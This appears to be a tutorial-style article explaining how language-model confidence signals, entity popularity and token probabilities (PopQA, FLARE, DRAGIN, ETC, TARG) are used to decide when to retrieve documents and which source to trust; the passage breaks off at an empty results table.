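# Using a language model's own confidence to decide when to retrieve and which source to trust

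## Two sources of answers and what confidence means

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model is given documents along with the question it has to answer. A search component, the retriever, picks the passages that seem closest to the question from a collection such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a search index of Wikipedia to a text generator with 400 million parameters.

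A language model with retrieval can draw its answers from two sources. *Memory*, which the technical literature calls parametric knowledge, is whatever the model can state from its trained weights, without any document. *Context* is the retrieved text in the model's prompt. Context is appealing largely because an operator can inspect a document index and replace it with a newer one, while a model's memory is hard to revise.

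The original design weighs documents against one another. For a question x, the retriever gives each passage z a probability, and the system adds up the generator's probabilities for an answer y over the top few passages:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The sum gives more weight to passages that the retriever rates highly, but it has no term for the answer the generator would have given without a passage. The generator's memory affects the result only through how it processes each passage, and the formula doesn't determine whether the search was worthwhile.

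### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant what it costs to post a letter. Most of the model's training text predates the last price rise, so on its own the model answers 73 cents. The system then retrieves a page that gives the price as 78 cents. The answer the model gives without context, 73 cents, is the *closed-book answer*. The answer the retrieved text states or implies, 78 cents, is the *context answer*. A difference between the two is a *knowledge conflict*.

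The page may give the current price, since prices go up and pages can be newer than training data, but it might instead describe a different class of mail or a price rise that the regulator later turned down. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts, which have one answer, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. The price of postage is a temporal fact, so both answers may have been right at different times, whereas if the two sources disagree about a static fact, at least one is wrong.

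Researchers also use "conflict" for two other situations. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) restates the usual division, in which a model can give contradictory answers when someone rephrases the question (intra-memory conflict) and retrieved documents can contradict each other (inter-context conflict). The postage case is a context-memory conflict, which is what "knowledge conflict" will mean unless qualified.

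Such conflicts are hard to find because nobody can read a model's memory directly. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) describes collecting the model's closed-book answers, comparing each with the document that accompanies the question, and discarding the cases where they agree. A common alternative, described in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), is to construct evidence that contradicts the closed-book answer. Whoever constructs the evidence also determines how often it is right, which matters when interpreting a finding that a model trusts documents too much or too little.

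### Two decisions

The system had to make two decisions to answer the postage question. It first had to decide whether to search, and the rule for deciding this is a *retrieval trigger*. It then had to decide whether to believe 73 or 78, which is *arbitration*.

These decisions draw on different information. A trigger runs before any document has arrived, so it can use only the question and the model. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) point out in *Know Before You Fetch* that even the retriever's own relevance scores come too late for it. Arbitration happens after retrieval and can take account of the document's date, publisher and fit to the question. A bad trigger runs an unnecessary search or fails to look up something the model doesn't know, whereas bad arbitration discards a right answer that the system already had.

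A natural candidate for guiding both decisions is the model's own confidence, and that word covers several quite different measurements.

### Four kinds of confidence signal

A *confidence signal* is any number taken from the model to measure how likely its answer is to be right. *Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts the methods for obtaining one into four families.

**Token probability and entropy.** A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer, but that product shrinks as answers get longer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) therefore uses the geometric mean. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root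 is about 0.71. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and is highest when many tokens are about equally likely. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) describes using the mean or maximum entropy over the answer's tokens.

These probabilities take almost no extra computation, since the model produces them anyway. But they mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. For example, a model that is confident the answer is Paris may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". One variant avoids this by showing the model the question with its proposed answer and measuring the probability of the token "True". Token probabilities can also be hard to get. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, could not get usable ones from any of the three commercial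 model services they worked with in July 2026.

A model's confidence can be measured by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and counting how often it gives the same answer. If seven of ten answers are "73 cents", the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread, so that "73 cents" and "$0.73" count as one answer. Sampling works with any model that returns text, but it requires generating every answer several times.

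To get a **stated confidence**, the system asks the model for a number between 0 and 1 and uses the reply as is. This takes little compute and works everywhere. But the number is generated text, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cautions that it could match the model's success rate on average without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular question.

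**Probes.** A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers a network computes while producing its output. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, and train the classifier to predict from them whether the model answered correctly. Running a probe takes very little extra computation. Training one requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

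All four methods can produce a number like 0.7. Whether it means a 70% chance of being right is a separate matter.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. With Y = 1 for a right answer and C for the confidence, calibration requires P(Y = 1 | C = p) = p for every value p that C takes.

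The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total number of answers. If 60 of 100 answers fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the other 40 fall in a bin with 0.5 for both, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

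*Discrimination* is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but could make calibration much worse.

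Two invented models show how far apart these properties can be. Both are right on 70% of questions.

Model A's confidence is 70% on every question. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence is useless for deciding when to retrieve, because any threshold sends either every question to the retriever or none of them. Lin and colleagues make the same observation about constant predictors in general.

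Model B states 95% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, and retrieving whenever confidence falls below 92% would select exactly the questions it gets wrong from memory. But it is very badly calibrated. With ten equal bins, the two confidence values fall in separate bins, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.31. With five bins, they share one, and the ECE for the same answers drops to about 0.24, so ECE figures from studies that use different bins are hard to compare.

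Suppose Model B also receives a document from a source known to be right 80% of the time, and keeps whichever answer has the higher probability. It always keeps its own answer, because its confidence is either 95% or 90%. It is therefore right on 70% of questions, while always copying the document would have given 80%. Model B could do much better by using the difference between its two confidence levels, since its right answers are marked 95% and its wrong ones 90%. If the document's errors are independent of the model's, keeping the answers marked 95% and taking the document's answer for the rest would be right on 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 of the questions, or 94%.

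Triggers and arbitration need different properties in a confidence signal. Dong and colleagues point out that if a system tunes its threshold on sample questions, only the ranking of the scores matters, because a recalibration that preserves their order cannot change which questions fall below the threshold. Calibration matters when a rule compares the confidence with a fixed outside number. In arbitration, that number is the document's reliability, which depends partly on the context prior, meaning how often the context is right in a given deployment before anyone examines the particular case.

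Model B is also easier to repair. Someone with labelled questions could learn that its answers at 95% are right and its answers at 90% are wrong, and relabel the scores accordingly. The recalibration methods that Guo and colleagues review adjust scores in a similar way, assuming that the labelled questions resemble the ones the system will receive later. Relabelling can't separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score.

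### When a search is worth making

Even a signal with perfect calibration and perfect ranking leaves out part of what a trigger needs. Let p be the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, r the chance that it answers correctly after retrieval, and c the cost of retrieving, in the same units (a cost of 0.05 means that the search has to add five percentage points to the chance of a right answer to be worth the time and money). The system should retrieve when

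r − p > c

The difference r − p is the *retrieval benefit*. Sah and colleagues state the rule more generally, comparing the expected gain in answer quality with a weighted cost. Confidence in the closed-book answer estimates p but not r. This is true by construction in the experiments of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who score each signal by whether it predicts that the closed-book answer is right.

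A trigger that retrieves when confidence is below a threshold therefore approximates the full rule. If r were 0.8 on every question and c were 0.05, a trigger with a threshold of 0.75 would match the rule exactly. Sah and colleagues need a weaker condition, that the expected benefit of retrieval falls as confidence rises, and they don't assume that this always holds. The table uses invented numbers to compare the full rule, with c = 0.05, to a trigger that retrieves whenever p is below 0.5.

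| Question | p | r | r − p | Retrieve if p < 0.5 | Retrieve if r − p > 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure, but a good page exists | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 | yes | yes |
| Obscure, and no useful page exists | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | yes | no |
| Half-remembered, and a good page exists | 0.7 | 0.95 | +0.25 | no | yes |
| Well known, but the search returns poor pages | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | no | no |

The row with p = r = 0.3 is a problem for confidence-based triggers because the model's confidence is rightly low, but retrieval doesn't help. This can happen when the index lacks the right page or when the question is unclear. For example, "What does it cost to post a letter?" has a different answer in every country, so a model without the user's location should have low confidence. The index may hold a hundred pages on postal rates, but none will show where the user lives. Lin and colleagues conclude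 that missing knowledge calls for retrieval and an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, and that a single confidence score can't distinguish these cases.

Retrieval can also change many answers without changing average accuracy. Dong and colleagues split its effect into a rescue rate, the share of questions where it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a harm rate, the share where it does the reverse. The average benefit is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. These rates also limit how much accuracy a trigger can add. Suppose retrieval rescues 15 questions in 100 and harms 5. Always retrieving then gets 10 more questions right than never retrieving. A perfect trigger would keep all 15 rescues and avoid all 5 harms, so it would get 5 more right than always retrieving. In general, a trigger can improve on the better of the two fixed policies by at most the smaller of the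 two rates. Where retrieval almost never does harm, a trigger can add very little accuracy to a system that always retrieves, so the main reason to use one is to reduce the number of searches.

The value of r also depends on arbitration. A model that ignores every page it reads has r = p on every question, however good the retriever is, so each search is a net loss of c.

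## Retrieving when an entity is little known: the PopQA study

A system can estimate p, the chance of a right answer from memory, without measuring anything from the model. Language models learn facts from text, so they should do better on subjects that people write about often. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used this idea to build a system that searches when a question is about an obscure subject and relies on the model's memory when the subject is famous.

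This trigger uses an entity's popularity instead of the model's confidence. Popularity is an external proxy for what the model knows, and its value is the same for every model. It is also a useful baseline for confidence signals, because there is little reason to read a model's activations if Wikipedia page views predict its errors just as well.

### Questions about famous and obscure subjects

Common question sets concentrate on well-known subjects, so Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They drew the facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, the triple (*Black*, director, Sanjay Leela Bhansali) becomes the question "Who was the director of Black?" PopQA covers 16 types of relation, including occupation, author and place of birth, and each has one handwritten question template. The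 sampling favoured better-known subjects because obscure ones would otherwise have made up most of the set. A reply counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

Popularity here means the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Counting how often the subject appears in the training text would be more direct, but it takes a great deal of computation, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. The subject's page views are also suitable for deciding when to retrieve, because the question names the subject but not the object, which is the answer.

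The researchers tested ten models: four sizes each of the openly available OPT and GPT-Neo, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. All ten are long obsolete, and their scores are only of historical interest.

For each model, the researchers correlated the logarithm of page views with whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). The correlation was about 0.4 for GPT-3 davinci-003 and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, the smallest GPT-Neo model. Even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in whether answers are right.

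The type of relation matters too. Models did well on "In what country is X?" however obscure X was, probably because names often hint at the country. They did worse on questions about directors, authors and occupations, where the larger models' accuracy depended much more on the entity's popularity.

Larger models were more accurate on questions about popular subjects but hardly more accurate on obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo 6B scored 15%, GPT-Neo 20B scored 16% and davinci-003 scored 19%. Retrieval helped far more than size on these questions, and GPT-Neo 2.7B with a retrieved passage beat davinci-003 without one.

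### Setting the threshold

The trigger compares the subject's page views with a threshold, and each relation type has its own. Setting it up and running it takes four steps:

1. Answer every question in a development set twice, once from memory and once with a retrieved passage, and record which answers are right.
2. For one relation type, try out possible thresholds. Take the answer with retrieval for subjects below the threshold and the answer from memory for the rest, and keep the threshold that gets the most questions right.
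3. Do the same for each of the other relation types.
4. For a new question, look up the subject's page views and retrieve only if they fall below the threshold for that relation.

Mallen and colleagues tuned the thresholds on 75% of PopQA and tested them on the remaining 25%, then averaged the results over 100 random splits.

Because the tuning compares answers with and without retrieval, the thresholds reflect r as well as p. They approximate the rule r − p > c with c set to zero, so the system retrieves even when the expected gain is tiny. But the approximation holds only on average, because the trigger treats two films with the same page views alike, regardless of what the index contains about each.

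### How much a trigger could gain

One table in the paper covers davinci-003 with Contriever, a neural retriever that supplied one Wikipedia passage per question. It groups the questions by whether the model answered correctly from memory and whether it answered correctly with the passage. The figures in brackets are recall@1, the share of questions in each group for which the top passage contained an accepted answer.

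| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% (0.83) | 10% (0.14) |
| Wrong from memory | 17% (0.88) | 49% (0.11) |

The model answers 24% of the questions correctly with or without retrieval, 10% only without it, and 17% only with it. Never retrieving therefore gets 24 + 10 = 34% right, and always retrieving gets 24 + 17 = 41%. A perfect trigger would retrieve only for the 17% that need it and score 24 + 10 + 17 = 51%. No trigger can beat always retrieving by more than ten points, because retrieval harms only 10% of the answers.

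Searching made no difference to accuracy on the 49% of questions in the last cell. The passage rarely contained the answer, so a better retriever might have helped, but a better trigger could only have reduced the number of searches.

The 10% of cases where retrieval did harm come mostly from bad passages. Recall@1 was 0.14 for these questions, against 0.42 overall, so about six times in seven the passage did not contain the right answer. In one example from Mallen and colleagues, davinci-003 correctly named Bhansali from memory as the director of *Black*. The retriever then found a page about Noel Black, an American director, and the model changed its answer to "Noel Black". In another example, the question was about the singer-songwriter Michael Shelley, and the retriever returned a page about a mathematician of the same name.

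In these cases, the model had the right answer but replaced it after reading a page about someone else, so the fault lies as much in choosing between sources as in searching. A rule that picked the right answer whenever either source had it would also score 51%, but it would have to search on every question. The perfect trigger reaches that score by skipping searches that would turn a right answer into a wrong one, such as the search that returned the page about Noel Black.

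### What the trigger achieved

The best adaptive system scored 46.5%, which was 5.3 points above the best fixed policy. It paired Contriever with GenRead, a technique in which the model writes its own background passage before it answers. GenRead improved davinci-003's answers without any search, so the ceiling for that system was probably not 51%. The score therefore doesn't show that the trigger closed about half the gap between 41% and 51%.

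The savings were substantial for the largest models. When Mallen and colleagues paired davinci-003 with BM25, a keyword retriever, the trigger retrieved passages for only 40% of the questions. Passages also make prompts longer, and at the prices of the time a thousand questions cost $0.46 without passages and $3.08 with passages from Contriever. The trigger cut GPT-3's costs by about half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they could answer so few questions without retrieval that the trigger almost always retrieved. On EntityQuestions, an existing question set about mostly obscure subjects, the trigger reduced costs by just 15% and only matched the accuracy of always retrieving.

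Newer models answer more PopQA questions correctly from memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions without documents, and their accuracy ranged from 39.6% for DeepSeek V3 to 62.0% for GPT-5.5. The comparison with the original study's 34% is rough because the sample and scoring differ. A model that is right from memory more often has more correct answers that a bad passage could change, while a better retriever returns fewer bad passages, so anyone using the method today would have to retune the thresholds for their own model and retriever.

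They would also need a way to get the popularity score. PopQA supplies a database entry for every subject, but ordinary questions come without one, so the score isn't available in realistic question answering, as *When to Retrieve* (2024) points out. To run the trigger as a baseline, *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) had to add an entity linker, a program that matches names in a question to database entries. A linker could confuse the film *Black* with Noel Black, just as the retriever did. For some questions, popularity is also irrelevant. For example, the number of people who read about postage has no bearing on whether the price of a stamp has gone up.

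### Counting facts instead of visitors

Page views measure how many people look up a subject, but a particular fact about a famous subject may be rare in a model's training data. For example, millions of people might read about an actor whose mother's name appears in only two articles.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, could measure this directly because they labelled the mentions of people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and trained a set of small models on the text. For each PopQA question, they counted the passages that mention both the subject and the answer. This count tracked the accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter model better than page views or separate counts for the subject or the answer. The same trend appeared in models from other developers, whose training text went beyond Wikipedia.

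Popularity is therefore a useful but fairly rough proxy. Counting the passages that mention the subject and the answer together is a better measure, but it is awkward to use as a retrieval trigger because it requires the answer. A system could have the model propose an answer and then count how often it occurs with the subject, but it would need access to the training text and would have to generate an answer before deciding whether to retrieve. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) bases a retrieval trigger on statistics from the training text and presents them as an objective alternative to the model's own uncertainty.

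*LMEnt* also supports the earlier finding about scale, at least among small models. Going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but helped little with rarer ones. Frequency alone doesn't determine what a model knows, however. As training went on, the largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

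### How often, or how consistently?

A model may also have seen a fact often in training, but in conflicting versions. For example, texts from different years may name different people as a country's president, and popularity doesn't indicate whether such conflicts exist.

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate popularity from changeability. They took questions from PopQA and used the number of Wikidata edits for each subject and relation to estimate how changeable the fact was. They showed three models documents in which they had replaced the true answer with a similar one. The documents shifted the models' answers less when the facts were changeable. Augenstein, a co-author, describes changeability as a stronger and more consistent predictor of this resistance than popularity.

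If that is right, any trigger would be less useful, because the model would make the least use of retrieved text on the facts that most need looking up. This would push r back towards p.

But the evidence is weak, because edit counts are a poor measure of whether a fact can change. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, point out that a film's director doesn't change, however often editors revise the entry. They repeated the measurement on MULAN, a dataset that identifies changeable facts by the type of relation. Documents shifted Llama 2's answers slightly less for changeable facts than for static ones on *DYNAMICQA* (6.61 against 6.86 on the study's scale), but more on MULAN (7.12 against 5.95).

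In both datasets, Llama 2 was less accurate from memory on changeable facts than on other facts, scoring 17.7% against 23.0% on DYNAMICQA and 38.6% against 56.2% on MULAN. A retrieval trigger based only on page views would not account for this difference.

Jeripity Venkata compared frequency, measured by page views, with consistency, measured by Wikidata edits, on the 450 PopQA questions. The two were uncorrelated (r = −0.002), so they measure different things. He had each model answer a question and then showed it a sentence with a wrong answer. Models kept their own answers more often when the subject was popular, but the number of edits did not predict whether they would. GPT-5.5, for instance, switched to the wrong answer on 94.6% of questions about the least popular third of subjects and 71.0% of those about the most popular third. When it saw the sentence before answering, it followed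 the sentence at least 97% of the time in every third.

The result for edits is only weak evidence that consistency doesn't matter, because Jeripity Venkata counted edits to the subject's whole entry rather than to the fact in question and, as he notes, PopQA consists mainly of stable facts. Frequency looks like the better predictor for such facts, but the question is still open for facts that change, which are a large part of the reason for using retrieval.

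### Popularity and free statements in newer models

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, checked the effect of popularity on newer models by having them list everything they could about an entity, rather than answer questions. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that a collection of reference texts supports, and recall, the share of facts in those texts that the model's statements cover. They defined popularity as the number of Wikidata statements about the entity, and each popularity group contained 200 entities.

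| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |

For DeepSeek V3.2, recall and precision both rise as entities become more popular, which is consistent with the PopQA study. GPT-5.4 covers more of the facts about popular entities, but a smaller share of its statements about them is correct. Popularity has little effect on Llama 4 Scout, whose recall stays around 0.09.

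The prompt asked for 50 to 100 facts or more about very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 about less popular ones, so GPT-5.4's lower precision on famous subjects doesn't show that it knows them less well. In a separate experiment, asking GPT-5.4 for more facts lowered its precision from about 66% to between 52% and 55%. The prompt also told models to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject, which GPT-5.4 sometimes did. Another language model, Llama 4 Scout, judged the statements, and it could count a true statement as unsupported if the reference passages didn't mention it.

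Precision on free statements is therefore a poor estimate of p. A model that lists facts can leave out those in which it has low confidence, but PopQA includes questions, such as who directed an obscure film, regardless of whether the model can answer them.

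## Retrieving when token probability is low: FLARE

The popularity trigger runs once per question, before the model has written anything. That works for one-line answers, but a longer answer can need facts that only come up partway through. For example, a summary of a politician's career needs a date for each campaign, and a search for the politician's name may return none of them. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces FLARE, which makes a new retrieval decision for every sentence, using the probabilities the model gives to its own tokens.

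### Drafting a sentence before searching

FLARE starts by searching with the user's question and drafts the opening sentence from the results. Each later sentence takes up to three steps:

1. The model drafts the sentence from the question and the text so far, with no documents in its prompt.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, FLARE keeps the draft.
3. Otherwise, FLARE turns the draft into a search query, retrieves documents, and has the model write the sentence again with those documents in its prompt.

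Let x be the question, y_<t the text before sentence t, ŝ_t the draft and D the retrieved documents. Then

y_t = ŝ_t, if every token of ŝ_t has probability ≥ θ

y_t = LM(D, x, y_<t), otherwise

FLARE never retrieves when the threshold θ is 0, because no token's probability can fall below it, and retrieves for practically every sentence when θ is 1. Each time it retrieves, it drops the documents from earlier searches to keep the prompt within the model's length limit.

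The draft makes a good query because it shows what the model is about to write, but it may contain the error that the search is meant to correct. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried two ways of removing doubtful material. One deletes every token with a probability below a second threshold, β. The other has a language model write a question whose answer is the doubtful phrase.

This illustration uses a false draft from the FLARE paper, "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", and treats each word as one token. The probabilities are invented.

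| Joe | Biden | attended | the | University | of | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

With θ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, "attended" and "Pennsylvania" both fall below θ, so FLARE searches. Only "Pennsylvania" is below β, and deleting it leaves the query "Joe Biden attended the University of". The question version would be "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Either query could find a page that names the University of Delaware, and the model would then rewrite the sentence.

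Now suppose "Pennsylvania" had a probability of 0.85. FLARE would still search, but only because the probability of "attended" is below 0.8, and it would use the whole false sentence as the query. If "attended" had also been above 0.8, FLARE would have kept the error without searching.

### What FLARE gained

Jiang and colleagues ran FLARE on davinci-003, which they class as a GPT-3.5 model, with at most 500 examples per task. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, such as why the founder of a company died, require combining two facts. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require everyday reasoning. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose answers should cover every interpretation, and a second version adds a hint about the ambiguity. For WikiAsp, the model writes summaries using information from the open web.

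The baselines were no retrieval, one search at the start, and methods that search repeatedly. The repeated searches happen every 16 tokens, at every sentence with the previous sentence as the query, or whenever the model writes a sub-question (on 2WikiMultihopQA only). Scores are the percentage of exact matches, except on WikiAsp, where they measure factual consistency.

| Task | No retrieval | One search | Best repeated-search baseline | FLARE |
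|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| StrategyQA | 72.9 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
| ASQA | 33.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| ASQA with hints | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| WikiAsp | 47.1 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

FLARE has the best score in every row, but some of the margins are small. StrategyQA had only 229 questions, so its 4.4-point lead over no retrieval there is about ten questions. FLARE also brought no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short dialogue replies and one of open-ended explanations.

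Most of the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA seems to come from what the system searches for rather than when it searches. When the system searched at every sentence, using the upcoming sentence as the query instead of the previous one raised the score from 39.0 to 48.8. Deleting low-probability tokens from the query raised it to 51.0.

To test the trigger, Jiang and colleagues varied θ from 0 to 1 and recorded how often FLARE searched. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score levelled off once FLARE searched on more than 60% of sentences, so additional searches neither helped nor hurt. On StrategyQA, the score fell once it searched on more than half. Searching on 40–80% of sentences usually worked well, but the θ that produces this rate varies. They tuned θ on development data and used 0.4 for StrategyQA and 0.8 for the other tasks.

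### What a low probability means

FLARE retrieves when a token's probability is low, on the assumption that the model is missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that large models tend to be well calibrated. But a token's probability can also be low because several wordings would fit. In the example, "attended" had a probability of 0.62 because "studied at" and "went to" would have fitted equally well, and retrieving a document could not help the model choose among them.

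The opposite error, in which a false token has a high probability, is worse. Biden was born in Pennsylvania, so a model could easily link his name to the wrong state's university. Even with a carefully tuned θ, FLARE can't catch such an error unless another token in the same sentence triggers retrieval.

The rule also penalises long sentences, because a single token is enough to trigger a search. Suppose each token independently has a 2% chance of falling below θ. A sentence of n tokens then triggers a search with probability

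1 − 0.98^n

The chance of triggering retrieval is 18% for a 10-token sentence, 45% for 30 tokens and 70% for 60, even if the model knows the facts equally well. Lowering θ doesn't solve the problem, because bringing the 30-token sentence down to 18% would require a chance per token of about 0.7%, and the 10-token sentence would then trigger retrieval only 6.5% of the time. Low-probability tokens probably cluster in real text, which would make the effect smaller than calculated here, but a longer sentence still has more chances to cross the threshold.

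### Which tokens should count

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, kept the idea of checking tokens during generation but gave them different weights. DRAGIN's score for token i is

S_i = H_i · a_i · s_i

H_i is the entropy of the model's distribution at position i. a_i is the largest attention weight that any later token places on token i, a rough measure of how much the following text depends on it. s_i is 0 for common function words such as "of" and 1 for everything else. DRAGIN searches when any token's score exceeds a threshold.

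In the Biden sentence, "attended" might have an entropy of 1.4 and an attention weight of 0.1, for a score of 0.14. "Pennsylvania" might have an entropy of 1.6 and a weight of 0.5, for a score of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, DRAGIN would flag "Pennsylvania" but not "attended". It then cuts the text at the flagged token and builds a query from the earlier words that receive the most attention from that position. These words can come from anywhere in the text, including the question.

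Su and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Using the same query method, Llama 2 13B scored 18.7% on IIRC, a reading comprehension dataset, with DRAGIN's trigger, 17.1% when it searched at every sentence, and 12.8% with FLARE's trigger. Using DRAGIN's trigger, attention-based queries scored 31.4% on HotpotQA, another dataset of multi-step questions, compared with 26.2% for FLARE's queries.

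Their results also cast doubt on how well FLARE transfers to other models. Across three models and four datasets, their version of FLARE did worse than no retrieval in nine of the twelve combinations. These models were much smaller than davinci-003, and the best threshold may differ between models.

DRAGIN's weighting reduces unnecessary searches caused by uncertainty about wording, but a confident error still has low entropy and so gets a low score. Longer text is also still more likely to trigger a search, because one token is enough. On StrategyQA, DRAGIN with Llama 2 13B searched 4.8 times per question, compared with 4.9 for a rule that searched at every sentence, so the trigger avoided almost no searches. DRAGIN also needs the model's attention weights, which some commercial services don't provide.

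Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, argued that DRAGIN often searches too late. In 33 of 100 cases that they checked by hand, the model had already written something wrong before the search. Their method, ETC, looks at how entropy changes from token to token, after removing function words. It uses the second difference,

Δ²H_i = H_{i+2} − 2H_{i+1} + H_i

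If entropy goes 0.2, 0.3, 1.2, the second difference is 0.8. If it rises steadily to the same level, as in 0.2, 0.7, 1.2, the second difference is 0. ETC averages each second difference with the previous one, giving less weight to outliers, and searches when the absolute value of the result reaches a threshold. A sharp fall in entropy can therefore also trigger a search. For example, the sequence 0.2, 1.2, 0.3 has a second difference of −1.9, but by then the model has already written the uncertain token.

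ETC cut the share of late searches to 22% and averaged 1.29 searches per question, compared with 3.31 for DRAGIN. With Llama 2 7B, its average score over four datasets was 0.344, compared with 0.307 for DRAGIN. Using the second difference may not matter much, since a version that used the first difference, the change from one token to the next, scored 0.341. With Llama 3 8B, ETC was the only repeated-search method to beat a single search at the start.

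Li and colleagues also judged 95% of DRAGIN's searches and 79% of ETC's to be redundant, meaning that the model could have answered correctly without them. If so, low confidence rarely indicates missing knowledge. But the models got only 15–17% of answers exactly right without retrieval on the same dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. In a related count, Li and colleagues treated a search as redundant whenever it failed to improve the answer, even if the answer was wrong both before and after the search. Such a search may show that the retriever failed rather than that the model already knew the fact.

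### Deciding once, from a short draft

*TARG* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) returned to deciding once per question whether to retrieve. The model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without documents, and TARG averages an uncertainty score over them. The fixed length and the average remove the length penalty, but averaging can hide one uncertain name among 19 easy tokens.

Wang and colleagues compared three scores: entropy, disagreement among three sampled drafts, and the margin between the two most likely tokens. The margin g is the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. TARG turns g into an uncertainty score, exp(−g), which equals the second token's probability divided by the first's. The score is 0.5 if the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and about 0.01 if they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01.

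Wang and colleagues recommend the margin over entropy because instruction-tuned models put more of their probability on a single token. Entropies then bunch together and, they say, no longer rank questions well. With Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, the entropy gate triggered a search on 76.0% of questions and scored 28.8%, while the margin gate triggered a search on 10.8% and scored 36.6%.

This comparison doesn't isolate signal quality. A narrower range does no harm if the questions stay in the same order, and a higher threshold would have made the entropy gate search less often. Always retrieving lowered accuracy on PopQA, so searching less would probably have raised the entropy gate's score. With Qwen2.5 7B, a somewhat smaller model, both gates searched on 12.4% of PopQA questions, and the margin gate scored only slightly higher than the entropy gate, 23.0% to 22.4%.

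TARG matches or improves on the accuracy of always retrieving while making 70–90% fewer searches. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2026), the journal version, repeats this figure. The table gives exact-match scores for the margin gate and the two fixed policies.

| Model | Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Margin gate | Share searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
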